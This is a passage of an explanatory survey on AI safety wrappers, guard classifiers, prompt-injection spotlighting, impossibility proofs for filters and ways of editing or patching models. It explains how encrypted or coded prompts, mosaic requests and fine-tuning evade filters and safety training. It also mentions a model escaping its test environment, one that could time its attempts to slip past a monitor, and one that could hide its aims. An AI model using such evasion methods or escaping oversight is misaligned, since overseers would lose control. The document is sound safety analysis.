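The appropriate response to a flag depends on this share. Refusing 4,905 harmless requests out of 10 million may be acceptable in order to stop 95 dangerous ones, particularly if a weaker model answers the users instead. But closing an account or calling the police after a single flag would be wrong about 98% of the time. If staff review every flag, they will read about 52 harmless exchanges for each harmful one and may start to dismiss flags out of habit.

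### Guard models that read a written policy

A trained classifier learns only from examples labelled according to a set of rules, so its developer has to retrain it when the rules change. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that avoid this step. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the developer supplies a written policy together with the text to check, and the model reasons about the policy before giving a verdict. For instance, a gaming forum could write its own rule about posts that discuss cheating and change it the next day without retraining the model.

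OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test with several policies at once, which counted an answer as correct only if the model got every policy right. The larger model scored 46.3%, the smaller one 43.6%, and GPT-5 with reasoning, a general-purpose model, 43.2%. OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still do better. Reasoning about every text is also slow and takes a lot of computing power. In some launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of the company's total computing power, even though OpenAI uses small classifiers to choose what to check in areas such as biology and self-harm.

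Newer models still struggle with complicated policies. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 15 models could list exactly which rules a conversation had broken. The best, GPT-5.5, was right in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, 35.3% when some rules made exceptions to others, and 12.9% when the policy also used invented concepts. A guard can correctly decide to block without naming every broken rule, so these figures are not miss rates. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) measured misses for AI agents that take actions with software tools. General-purpose models and one specialised decision model, used as guards without further training on such policies, let through 10% to 17% of the attempted actions that broke the rules. Claude Sonnet 5, given the policy but no guard, did about as well, breaking the rules in 13% to 15% of test cases.

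A guard may also ignore the policy and judge by what it learned in training. In an experiment described in *LPG* (2026), researchers took conversations that broke a rule and deleted that rule from the policy, so that the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a model built to read policies, changed its verdict in only 36% of cases, while a small general-purpose model with reasoning switched on did so in 82%. Editing the policy is quick, but developers need to check that the verdicts have changed.

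### A wrapper for teams that rent their model

A company that rents its model cannot use a probe, but the Enmo Safety wrapper from Intel needs only the model's input and output text. Khan and colleagues built it from text-matching rules for ten kinds of harm and for typical jailbreak wording. The matches determine a risk score from 0 to 4, and each kind of match adds its own guidance to the system prompt. If the score is high and the answer looks like a set of instructions, the wrapper replaces the answer with a refusal.

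The wrapper marks outside documents so that the model will treat them as data, a technique called spotlighting. This protects against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document that the model will read.

The wrapper can update itself. A language model reads up to eight failures and proposes one change, such as a new rule or an extra sentence in the prompt. Fixed checks reject proposals that are too long or that contain phrases like "always comply". The system then compares the old and new versions on separate test items, and restores the old version exactly if the new one adds any unsafe answers or raises refusals of harmless requests by more than two percentage points. In the first experiment, the fixed checks stopped five of eleven proposals and the comparison stopped four.

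Both surviving proposals told the model to refuse less. They suited Claude Haiku 4.5, the model the researchers had used for the updates, because it refused many harmless tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex had no such refusals to correct. With the wrapper, its rate of unsafe answers rose from 8.0% to 13.3% in a test of 150 items. The wrapper fixed four items and broke ten, a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.18, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise 18% of the time if the wrapper had no effect).

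Khan and colleagues later found that the model grading the answers had wrongly counted some summaries as obeying a hidden instruction when they merely mentioned it. These errors cannot explain the increase, because successful injections had fallen and the added harm came from openly harmful requests. With a corrected grader, a revised wrapper and 290 new items, GPT-5.3-Codex gave unsafe answers to 2.3% of attacks without the wrapper and 1.9% with it, which was again not a significant difference.

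The largest test covered six models, each with 225 attacks and 75 harmless requests. The researchers ran every combination once.

| Model | Unsafe answers to 225 attacks, no wrapper | Spotlighting only | Full wrapper | p, none vs full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI Code 1.1 Flash | 29 | 26 | 16 | 0.035 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23 | 22 | 8 | 0.036 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12 | 9 | 10 | 0.238 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 11 | 9 | 8 | 1.000 |
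| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 0.210 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9 | 6 | 11 | 0.648 |

Only MAI Code 1.1 Flash and Gemma 4 31B improved significantly, and they had the most unsafe answers to begin with. The evidence is weak even for them. Khan and colleagues ran 18 such comparisons without correcting for their number, and about one in 20 would come out significant by chance. The p-values also seem to cover refusals of harmless requests. For example, unsafe answers from Qwen3.8 27B fell from 11 to 8, but the reported p-value is 1.000, which a test of unsafe answers alone could not give.

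Spotlighting stopped every injection that would otherwise have succeeded on all six models. It accounted for most of the improvement on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.8 27B, and on Claude Haiku 5.5 and GLM-5.3 Flash it did better alone than as part of the full wrapper. On the two weakest models it made little difference, and most of their improvement came from the longer safety prompt.

The text-matching rules contributed little. Models were no safer on attacks the rules caught than on those they missed, and simple spelling changes cut the share of attacks caught from 38.7% to 0.4%. When no rule matched, the wrapper sent the model a message that reported no sign of harm and instructed it to complete the task, which gave disguised attacks extra encouragement. Claude Haiku 5.5 complied with none of 25 disguised requests for harmful actions without the wrapper and four with it. Rewording the message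 removed the effect, but the models then refused more harmless tasks.

### The same wrapper on different models

A corrector that rewrites answers shows even larger differences between models. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, trained a small language model to take a question and another model's answer and write a better answer. Its training data consisted of questions x, original answers y_o and corrected answers y_c, written by people or by stronger models. Training adjusts the corrector to minimise

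−log μ(y_c | y_o, x),

where μ is the probability it gives to the corrected answer. The researchers first trained it to copy some answers unchanged, which helps it learn to leave good answers alone. Since the corrector never needs the main model's weights, they could train it once and attach it to 11 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The cost of training it also stays the same however large the main model is.

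On one set of harmful questions, the middle-sized corrector raised the harmlessness score of Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, by 70.7% and its helpfulness by 38.2%. On the same questions, it raised the harmlessness of Llama 2 70B Chat, which had extensive safety training, by only 4.1% and lowered its helpfulness by 6.6%.

Both the corrector and the Intel wrapper can be used with any model, but how much they help depends on what the model already does well. A wrapper that fixes a weak model may do nothing for a strong one, or undo some of its good behaviour. Khan and colleagues therefore advise deployers to measure the bare model first, always mark untrusted text, and add the rest of the wrapper only if the bare model gives unsafe answers often enough to leave room for improvement.

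## Which dangers can a wrapper not remove?

A wrapper works only if every request has to pass through it. Anthropic's customers cannot get around the classifiers on Fable 5 because they never receive the model's weights. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without any filter, system prompt or monitoring, and the developer has no way of noticing.

### When other people hold the weights

A wrapper can't prevent deliberate misuse of an openly released model, because whoever runs the model decides whether to use the wrapper. Moonshot AI, for example, publishes the 2.8 trillion weights of *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, with instructions for running them. At one byte per weight, they fill about 2.8 terabytes of memory, so running the model requires a cluster of specialised chips, which anyone with enough money can rent. Moonshot could publish a safety classifier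 with the weights, and a business building an honest product would have good reason to use it, but someone planning an attack would leave it out.

Releasing a model's weights defeats the wrapper completely, so any protection against someone who has them must be in the weights themselves. Moonshot left security-related data out of the later stages of training, but Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that the released model still succeeded in 81.0% of the company's own tests of writing software exploits, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that data. Changes to the weights also may not last, since the Frontier Model Forum warns that fine-tuning on a few dozen harmful examples is sometimes enough to undo safety training. Releasing the weights therefore weakens most of the alternatives to a wrapper too.

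Theft has the same effect. A thief who copied the weights of Fable 5 could run the model without its classifiers. The refusals that the model learned in training would last only until the thief fine-tuned them away. A developer who relies mainly on wrappers has to keep the weights secure for as long as the model could do serious damage.

How much this matters depends on how good open models are. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days since a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

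The gap between open and closed models looks wider in cybersecurity. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the strongest open model on the research group Epoch AI's cybersecurity index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute tested two slightly older open models and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

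People disagree about how much harm follows. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to produce working attacks on Firefox for about $1,000 each. In early autumn the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that even an accidental release of Claude Mythos in April would have sped up existing cyber risks without changing their nature. After a wave of serious vulnerabilities came to light in October, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely kept to that view but admitted being nervous about it. Finding a flaw is only one of several steps in an attack, and defenders can use the same models to find flaws first.

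### Two proofs that filters cannot be perfect

Even if everyone has to go through the wrapper, there are mathematical limits to what a filter can detect. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) studies filters that judge a text by its meaning rather than checking it for forbidden words. It begins with computer programs. Rice's theorem shows that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. The theorem therefore rules out a filter that never makes a mistake about malware. Strictly, it applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory, but virus scanners have trouble with real programs too, especially when the author tries to hide what the program does.

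Their second result covers ordinary text of limited length, and needs three assumptions:

1. The model can rewrite its answer in any reversible code that the user describes.
2. A coded text is as harmful as the original if the person receiving it can decode it.
3. The filter does not know which codes the user knows.

Under these assumptions, a filter on the model's answers has to allow everything or forbid everything. Suppose it allows text A and forbids text B. There is a reversible code that swaps A and B and leaves every other text unchanged. If the model composes B and then applies the code, the filter receives A. A user who knows the code can turn A back into B, so by the second assumption the filter should forbid A too. The same argument applies to every other text the filter allows.

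The weak point is the code, because anyone who knows a code that swaps A and B must already have B and has no reason to ask for it. As Glukhov and colleagues recognise, a real attacker needs a general code that they can use without knowing the answer in advance. Many such codes turn text into gibberish, which a filter can block. A filter that reads the request together with the answer may also notice the user describing the code. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 lost much of its ability when it disguised its answers. The proof rules out a perfect filter but doesn't show how often a good one would fail.

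Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) address the gibberish problem in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* with a proof in which the harmful requests read like ordinary ones. They consider a prompt filter that runs much faster than the model and cannot look at the model's weights while in use. The filter must let ordinary harmless prompts through, and these must be highly varied. They prove that for any source of such harmless prompts, there is some model, and some source of harmful prompts for it, for which no such filter can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

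The theorem depends on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to set and slow to solve. The best-known kind starts with two secret prime numbers, p and q, whose product is n. The solver has to take a number r, square it t times, and keep only the remainder after dividing by n:

r^(2^t) mod n

As far as anyone knows, a solver without p and q must do the squarings one after another, and extra computers don't help. The person who set the puzzle can first reduce the exponent 2^t to its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). For example, let p = 3, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 5, so that n = 33. The solver gets 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4. The setter divides 2⁵ = 32 by 20, keeps the remainder 12, and finds that 2¹² = 4,096 also leaves 4 when divided by 33. With large primes and t equal to a billion, the solver must do a billion squarings, while the setter still needs very few steps.

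In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to such a puzzle as the key. Good encryption produces digits that look random, so the attacker can substitute them for the random digits a language model uses to choose among likely next words. The resulting prompt reads like any other. The model in the theorem recovers the digits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. The filter has too little time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution the prompt looks harmless.

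Ball and colleagues also prove a result about filters on the model's answers that holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. They define harm by what happens when somebody acts on the answer, which neither the model nor the filter can look up. Under this definition, there is a model that can produce harmful answers that no efficient filter can tell from safe ones. Real cases would be plans whose damage becomes apparent only when someone carries them out, such as Ball and colleagues' example of a complicated business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain kinds of customers.

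They admit that the model in their main theorem is contrived. Ordinary models don't search prompts for hidden puzzles, so someone would have to build or train one to do it. But they argue that contrived weaknesses have turned into real ones before, citing the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from users of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, which exploited a flaw that people had regarded as a curiosity. They also prove versions of the theorem in which the model and the attacker share a secret key. Even much slower filters fail in those versions. The theorems are therefore most relevant to a model that its user has reason to distrust, such as one with a planted back door. The theorems are little help in predicting how well a filter will stop ordinary jailbreaks of an ordinary model.

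### How developers can get around the proofs

The theorem about prompts doesn't apply if the filter is as capable as the model, for example a second copy of it. Ball and colleagues object that somebody then has to make sure the filter is safe, and that anyone who trusts such a capable filter could use it in place of the model. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because a filter that can answer only "allow" or "block" can do harm in far fewer ways than a model that writes code and sends email, and judging an answer is usually easier than producing one. But a second copy may have the same blind spots as the first.

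The filter can also be a probe, which reads the model's activations. The theorem about prompts assumes that the filter reads only text and has too little compute to repeat the model's work. A probe doesn't have to repeat that work, because once the model has decoded a hidden request, the activations contain the result. Ball and colleagues limit their conclusion to filters without access to the model's internals, so it does not cover probes. However, nobody has proved that a probe would detect the decoded request, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that probes can fail on unfamiliar or complicated cases.

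Finally, a filter doesn't have to be perfect if it makes misuse difficult. Glukhov and colleagues themselves recommend treating this as a computer security problem, where engineers routinely control access and monitor users to limit damage they can't rule out. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, thinks attackers will prefer open models with the safety training removed and are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, because dedicated teams monitor and block attackers there.

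That supports wrappers on closed models, but it also limits what they can achieve. Once a closed model is harder to misuse than the best open one, making it harder still will not stop an attacker for whom the open model is good enough. In cybersecurity, even a perfect filter would keep a new ability from such attackers for only about four to seven months, given the current gap between closed and open models. The delay is still useful because software companies can fix many flaws in that time. The filter adds little protection against abilities that open models already have.

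### Harm that no single request shows

A filter can judge only the text it is given. Glukhov and colleagues describe "mosaic prompts", in which an attacker asks for several harmless things in separate conversations and combines the answers. For example, an attacker could separately request many of the parts of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), because those parts also occur in legitimate software. The attacker needs to know how the parts fit together, so the method is more useful to experts than to amateurs.

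Sometimes even a model's finished output is harmless by itself. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) point out that "phishing emails are just regular emails". The text is a request to open a link before a deadline, and the harmful part is the linked web page, which is never shown to the model. A filter could block phishing emails only by also blocking legitimate emails of the same kind.

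Retraining doesn't solve this problem, because the model has no more information than the filter. A developer could remove the ability from the model, but honest users would lose it too. The better remedy is to look at more than one request. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that investigating an account with hundreds of requests is much easier than judging each request as it arrives, and that an attack that has already happened can be evidence of the user's intent.

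Counting flags per account can work much better than acting on each flag. Suppose a weak detector flags 5% of requests from honest users and 30% of those from attackers, and that the flags are independent. If the provider acted on every flag, it would act against about 64% of honest users within 20 requests. If it acted only on accounts with at least five flags in 20 requests, it would catch about 76% of attackers and only 0.3% of honest users. But an attacker who spread the 20 requests over 20 accounts would never reach five flags on any account, so providers also need to make it hard to open many accounts. Counting flags also catches people only after they have received some answers, so it works better against long projects than against a single dangerous question.

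### When withholding an answer does harm

A wrapper that withholds an answer sometimes has no good fallback to offer, for example when someone urgently needs correct medical advice and has nobody else to ask. Stopping a software agent can also cause damage itself, for example if the wrapper interrupts the agent after it has deleted the old copy of a database but before it has written the new one.

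Engineers can reduce this danger without changing the model, by having the agent work on a copy or by checking the whole plan before the first step. Where neither is possible and no fallback is good enough, the system needs a more accurate model, which may mean retraining the current one or using a different one.

### Is safety a property of the model or of the system?

All the dangers discussed so far come from users or from mistakes. A model might also pursue aims that its developers did not intend. A wrapper can restrain such a model but leaves its aims in place, much as a shielded agent may keep choosing dangerous actions, which the shield then replaces.

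Some engineers think a wrapper is enough. The blog post *AI Safety Is a Category Error* describes a hypothetical system that can only output "HotDog" or "Not HotDog" about a photograph. That system can't do much harm, however clever the model inside is and whatever it may be planning. Narayanan and Kapoor argue more generally that, with few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it. They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, including in places the AI developer doesn't control, such as email scanners.

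However, they were writing mainly about misuse, and say their argument applies less strongly to other failures. They also make an exception for material that is harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children, which they think models should learn to refuse. Their main argument is that the model lacks the information to recognise a bad user. If the danger comes from the model's own aims, the filter is the one that lacks information, because the model may have information about those aims that the filter has to infer from the outputs.

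Ball and colleagues take the opposite position, that a system cannot be safe if its intelligence is in one component and its judgment in another. They are criticizing a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and others to guard powerful agents with a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. Ball's theorems do not quite prove that such a separation is unsafe, because they rely on specially constructed models and apply only to filters without access to the model's internals. But a system like the one in the hot dog example is safe because it has only two possible outputs, while an agent that writes and runs programs has an enormous number.

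How well a wrapper restrains such an agent depends on what happens after the wrapper catches a harmful attempt. Suppose it stops 99% of a model's harmful attempts, independently. If it blocks them but lets the model carry on, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the operators shut the model down the first time it is caught, the model succeeds only if its first attempt gets through, which has a 1% chance. In practice, a capable model might wait until it could make an attempt the wrapper would miss, in which case the attempts would not be independent. Outside restraints have already failed at least once. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes an incident in July in which a model escaped from its test environment and broke into another organisation's network.

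Shutting the model down also leaves its developers with the same weights. Every new product built on them, and every copy the developers use internally, would need an equally strong wrapper. This is the strongest reason to make the model itself safe. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls a model's safety across all its possible uses "upstream" and the safety of a particular system in its setting "downstream". A wrapper provides downstream safety, so each deployer has to provide it again.

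Replying to Narayanan and Kapoor, Cullen (2024) argues in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system, and that blanket rules against either are unhelpful. The source of the danger is a reasonable guide to where a measure belongs. When people misuse a closed model, the system's operators have better information than the model does, and changing the model can't make up the difference. If the model itself has bad aims, a wrapper can delay harm, but only a change to the model can remove the aims, and even then training might merely teach the model to hide them.

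## How is a trained model corrected from the inside?

A developer can change the model itself without fully retraining it by editing its activations or weights, or by adding a removable patch. Researchers have tried these methods mostly on refusals, toxic language and outdated facts, which are easier to measure than a model's aims.

### Steering the activations

For each token, a layer of a language model produces a list of activations, often thousands of numbers long. The list is a point in a space with one dimension per number, and some traits, such as a tendency to refuse requests, correspond roughly to a direction in that space. Activation steering moves the point in that direction while the model runs.

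Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, steered Llama 2 7B Chat, a model that Meta released in 2023. They collected harmful requests, such as how to hot-wire a car, each with one answer that refused and one that complied. At each layer they subtracted the average activations on the second kind of answer from the average on the first:

v = mean(h on desired answers) − mean(h on undesired answers)

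They then added a multiple of this steering vector to the activations at layers 2 to 22, for every token:

h′ = h + αv

α sets how much of v is added to the activations. Suppose a layer has only two activations, which average (3, 1) on refusals and (1, 2) on compliant answers, so the difference v is (2, −1). Suppose also that the model refuses whenever the first activation is larger than the second. A jailbreak gives (1, 3), so the model complies. With α = 1, the jailbreak's activations become (3, 2) and the model refuses. But a harmless question's activations change from (0.5, 3) to (2.5, 2), so the model refuses that too. With α = 0.75, the jailbreak gives (2.5, 2.25) and the harmless question gives (2, 2.25), so the model refuses only the jailbreak. The usable range of α may be narrow, and nobody knows it in advance.

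Steering Llama 2 against jailbreaks improved its safety only slightly compared with how much it reduced the quality of its responses. Without steering, 20.3% of attacks succeeded, and the model scored 6.53 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations graded by GPT-4. At a steering strength of 0.5, 19.3% of attacks succeeded and the score fell to 6.05. At 0.75, the figures were 17.6% and 4.67. Stickland and colleagues find the loss of quality unsurprising because steering produces activations that did not occur in training.

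The same technique did much better against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. When a user suggested a randomly chosen answer to a multiple-choice question, the unsteered model picked it 71% of the time. A vector built from 40 examples cut this to 41% and raised the share of correct answers from 28% to 37%, while the MT-Bench score fell only to 6.45.

Such differences may arise partly because some behaviours have no single direction. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found that steering helped on average but often had the opposite of the intended effect on individual inputs. It worked better when the differences between paired examples all pointed roughly the same way. A developer can check whether they do before deploying a vector.

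### Steering only when a classifier objects

Most requests are harmless and gain nothing from steering. Stickland and colleagues therefore put a classifier in front, which changes the formula to

h′ = h + g(x)αv,

where g(x) is 1 if the classifier flags the request x and 0 if it doesn't. When g(x) is 0, the model computes exactly what it would have computed anyway. The average loss of quality on harmless requests is therefore about the false alarm rate times the loss from steering. As with a fallback to a weaker model, a false alarm leaves the user with a slightly worse answer instead of a refusal.

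Steering every MT-Bench request at a strength of 0.5 lowered the score by 0.48 points. A probe wrongly flagged 20% of the requests, so steering only those should lower the score by about 0.10, and the measured drop was 0.10. Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier, flagged none of the requests, and the score returned to 6.53.

However, the attack success rate with Llama Guard 2 was 20.0%, barely below the unsteered model's 20.3%. The classifier flagged only about 70% of the test's adversarial prompts, partly because some of them weren't clearly harmful. In this experiment, conditional steering removed the side effects but also most of the benefit, which had been only one percentage point.

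To make stronger steering tolerable, the researchers first fine-tuned the model so that its steered answers to ordinary requests stayed close to its original ones. At a strength of 0.5, this version let through 17.7% of attacks and scored 6.43. Ordinary safety fine-tuning gave the same score and let through 14.3%. It took about 50 minutes on one chip, compared with 12 hours for the training that prepared the model for steering. Combining the two methods lowered the share of attacks that got through to 13.5%, a reduction of a third, although the paper's abstract reports a 44% reduction. Stickland and colleagues conclude that steering is a useful addition to fine-tuning but doesn't replace it.

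The model's own activations can supply the condition, without a separate classifier. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) uses a second vector to detect which requests need steering, because plain steering towards refusal made models refuse everything. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) make the strength of the steering depend on the activations. They had three open-weight models play hundreds of characters, such as a pirate or a ghost, and subtracted the average activations in those roles from the average when the model behaved as its usual self. This gave them a direction for measuring how far the model is from its normal "assistant" character.

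Emotional conversations and questions about the model's own nature tended to push models away from that character. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Lu and colleagues measured the normal range of activations along this direction and moved activations back only when they left it. This method, called activation capping, reduced harmful and bizarre answers without a measured loss of ability. Most conversations stay within the range, so capping doesn't affect them.

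### Removing a direction from the weights

Steering has to run on every query. ProFS, which removes toxic directions from the weights, needs to run only once. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, describe the procedure:

1. Run the model on pairs of toxic and harmless sentences, and subtract the activations on each harmless sentence from those on its toxic partner.
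2. Remove from these differences the average activation on harmless text, which mostly reflects common words and punctuation.
3. Find the few directions that account for most of what remains, using singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main patterns in a table of numbers. Put them in the columns of a matrix V.
4. Multiply the selected weights W by a projection matrix P:

P = I − VVᵀ, W′ = PW

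Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves everything unchanged, and VVᵀ picks out the toxic part. In two dimensions, let the toxic direction be (0.6, 0.8) and suppose a layer outputs (2, 1). The output's component along that direction is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The edit subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component in the toxic direction. The edited weights do this for every input, so the developer needs no classifier but can't limit the edit to harmful requests.

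Uppaal and colleagues compared ProFS with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of fine-tuning on pairs of better and worse answers. On GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, ProFS cut the toxicity score from 48% to 26.8% using 500 pairs of sentences, while DPO cut it to about 36% using 2,000 pairs. ProFS did slightly more damage to the model's general language ability. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 29.7 to 32.5 with ProFS and to 29.9 with DPO. On the larger Mistral 7B, the average score on seven general tests fell from 64.2 to 63.6 with ProFS and rose to 65.3 with DPO.

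ProFS also works when some labels are wrong. Swapping the toxic and harmless labels on a pair reverses the sign of the difference but leaves it on the same line, and ProFS uses only the line. The edit worked almost as well when half the labels were wrong, whereas DPO became less effective. But ProFS depends heavily on choosing the right directions. When the researchers skipped step 2, toxicity fell to 9.9%, but perplexity rose to 94.9 and the model wrote nonsense.

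### Rewriting a single fact

An older family of edits changes individual associations, such as the name of a country's president. The best-known methods are ROME (2022) and MEMIT (2023), both by Kevin Meng and colleagues. They treat part of a layer as a memory whose weights W turn a "key" k (the activations for a subject such as "United States") into a "value" that leads to the answer. The researchers first locate the layers that matter most for the fact, then find a value v that would make the model give the new answer, and calculate the change to W needed to produce v from k.

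Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, give the MEMIT formula, which for a single edit is

Δ = (v − Wk)kᵀ(kkᵀ + K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹

The first bracket is the gap between the value the developer wants and the one the model now produces. K₀ contains the keys for the knowledge that the edit should preserve. If that knowledge doesn't use k's direction, the edit closes the whole gap. If it uses that direction nine times as heavily as k does, the edit closes only a tenth of the gap, because a larger change would disturb too much of the preserved knowledge. ROME instead stores the new fact exactly.

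A single edit usually does little harm, but the damage accumulates over many edits. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that edited models lost other facts and skills slowly at first, then collapsed. With MEMIT, the collapse began after about 1,400 edits. With ROME, a single bad edit could disable the model. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) provides a corrected implementation that better preserves general performance over many edits. Models can also fail much sooner. In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), which tested edits to medical knowledge, Llama models edited one fact at a time with MEMIT scored zero on general knowledge and school mathematics. AlphaEdit, a later method that takes past edits into account, preserved most of the models' abilities after 100 edits.

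Even AlphaEdit failed within 2,000 successive edits when Liu and colleagues tested it on Llama 3 8B, but the model still worked after 10,000 edits when they calculated them all together. They argue that each successive edit starts from weights that earlier edits have already shifted. If the method ignores past edits, the possible shift in the weights grows in proportion to the number of edits. If it takes them into account, as AlphaEdit does, the possible shift grows only logarithmically, but still without limit. Liu and colleagues derived a way of adding edits one by one that gives the same weights as calculating them all at once, apart from rounding errors.

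*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the damage from repeated edits to a few dominant directions in the weights on which general ability depends. The edits gradually disrupt these directions, and protecting them preserved much of the models' ability over as many as 20,000 edits. *ManiEdit* (2026) reports accuracy within one or two percentage points of the original on three language tests after 500 edits to longer passages. With two rival methods, accuracy had dropped to almost zero after 100 edits.

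A developer who fixes each reported mistake with a quick edit should therefore keep the original weights and a record of every edit. They can then recalculate all the edits together from the original weights instead of adding each new edit to an already edited model.

### Patches that the developer can remove

A stored weight difference is the simplest separable patch. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model, subtracts the original weights and keeps the result. SafePatching, the method of Zhao and colleagues, makes two such differences from the same harmful questions and answers. For the first, it trains a copy away from the harmful answers, by moving the weights in the direction that makes those answers less likely. For the second, it trains another copy towards them, which strips out the model's habit of refusing:

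P_safe = θ_away − θ, P_free = θ_towards − θ

The first patch alone eliminated harmful answers on one test, but the model then refused 98.4% of the harmless requests on another. With the second alone it refused none of them but answered 87.7% of the harmful requests. SafePatching adds both, after thinning them out so that they interfere less with each other and with the model's other abilities:

θ_new = θ + (αP̃_safe + βP̃_free)/p

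The tildes mark the thinned patches, α and β set their strengths, and p is the fraction of each patch that remains. Dividing by p makes up for the missing entries. If a quarter of the entries remain, each becomes four times as large. The method also favours weights that matter a lot to the first patch but not to the second.

TRACE, from Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, is for companies that sell fine-tuning. A customer's training data can remove a model's refusals, and the company would like to restore them without handling each customer separately. TRACE simulates a bad customer. It trains a copy of the model for one step on a mixture of harmful and ordinary data, then freezes the copy and trains a patch φ that makes it refuse harmful requests and still do ordinary tasks. It repeats the two steps while the copy gets steadily worse, so the patch learns to work at every stage of the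 damage. The company then adds the same patch to every customer's model:

θ_deployed = θ_customer + φ

Disentangled Safety Adapters leave the weights and activations of the main model alone. Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, attach a small network that reads the activations the main model has already computed and produces its own scores z for the next token. The system mixes the two sets of scores before turning them into probabilities:

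softmax[λz_model + (1 − λ)z_adapter]

Suppose a model starting its answer gives "Sure" a score of 4 and "Sorry" a score of 2. If these were the only options, it would choose "Sorry" 12% of the time. If the adapter scores them 0 and 5 and λ is 0.5, the mixed scores are 2 and 3.5, and the chance of "Sorry" rises to 82%. A second adapter sets λ to 1 for requests it classifies as safe, so that only the main model answers them. This is conditional steering with only one pass, which is possible because the adapters never alter what they read. Stickland's probe read layer 20 while the steering began at layer 2, so the model had to process a request twice, once to classify it and once to answer it.

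The smallest patch is a learned prefix. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan et al., 2025) puts 50 artificial tokens in front of the user's text. Each token is a list of numbers that training can adjust freely, because it need not match any real word. For Llama 2 7B, the prefix has about 200,000 numbers, or 0.003% of the model's size. With the model's weights frozen, the researchers first train the prefix to make the model imitate a safer model's answers, then to make those answers more likely than the original model's.

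| Patch | Models | Change in safety | Change in usefulness | Fine-tuning in the same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafePatching | Llama 2 7B Chat | Harmful answers 31.7% → 3.3% | Average task score 40.35 → 39.99; false refusals 8% → 5.6% | Training away from harmful answers: 0.6% harmful, task score 39.32, false refusals 44.4% |
| TRACE | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B | Safe answers 1–20% → 94–100% | Task accuracy within 1.7 points | Brief safety fine-tuning: 2–100% safe |
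| Safety adapters with classifier | Zephyr 7B | Harmfulness score down 93% | 98% of MT-Bench score kept | Score down 93%, 90% of MT-Bench kept |
| Learned prefix | Llama 2 7B | Toxicity down 69% | Minor change on a general knowledge test | Toxicity down 73% |

The patches match or beat fine-tuning in most of these tests, but several of the comparisons make them look better than they are. SafePatching has the fullest evidence, because Zhao and colleagues measured both missed harm and false refusals. Li and colleagues tested whether TRACE preserved skill at summarising, database queries and mathematics, but not whether the patched models refused harmless requests that sound dangerous, a mistake that a patch trained to refuse could easily make. They leave these cases, and attackers who adapt to the patch, to future work. TRACE did avoid a failure of one rival, SafeDelta, which made a Llama model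 safe but cut its mathematics score from 40% to 2%.

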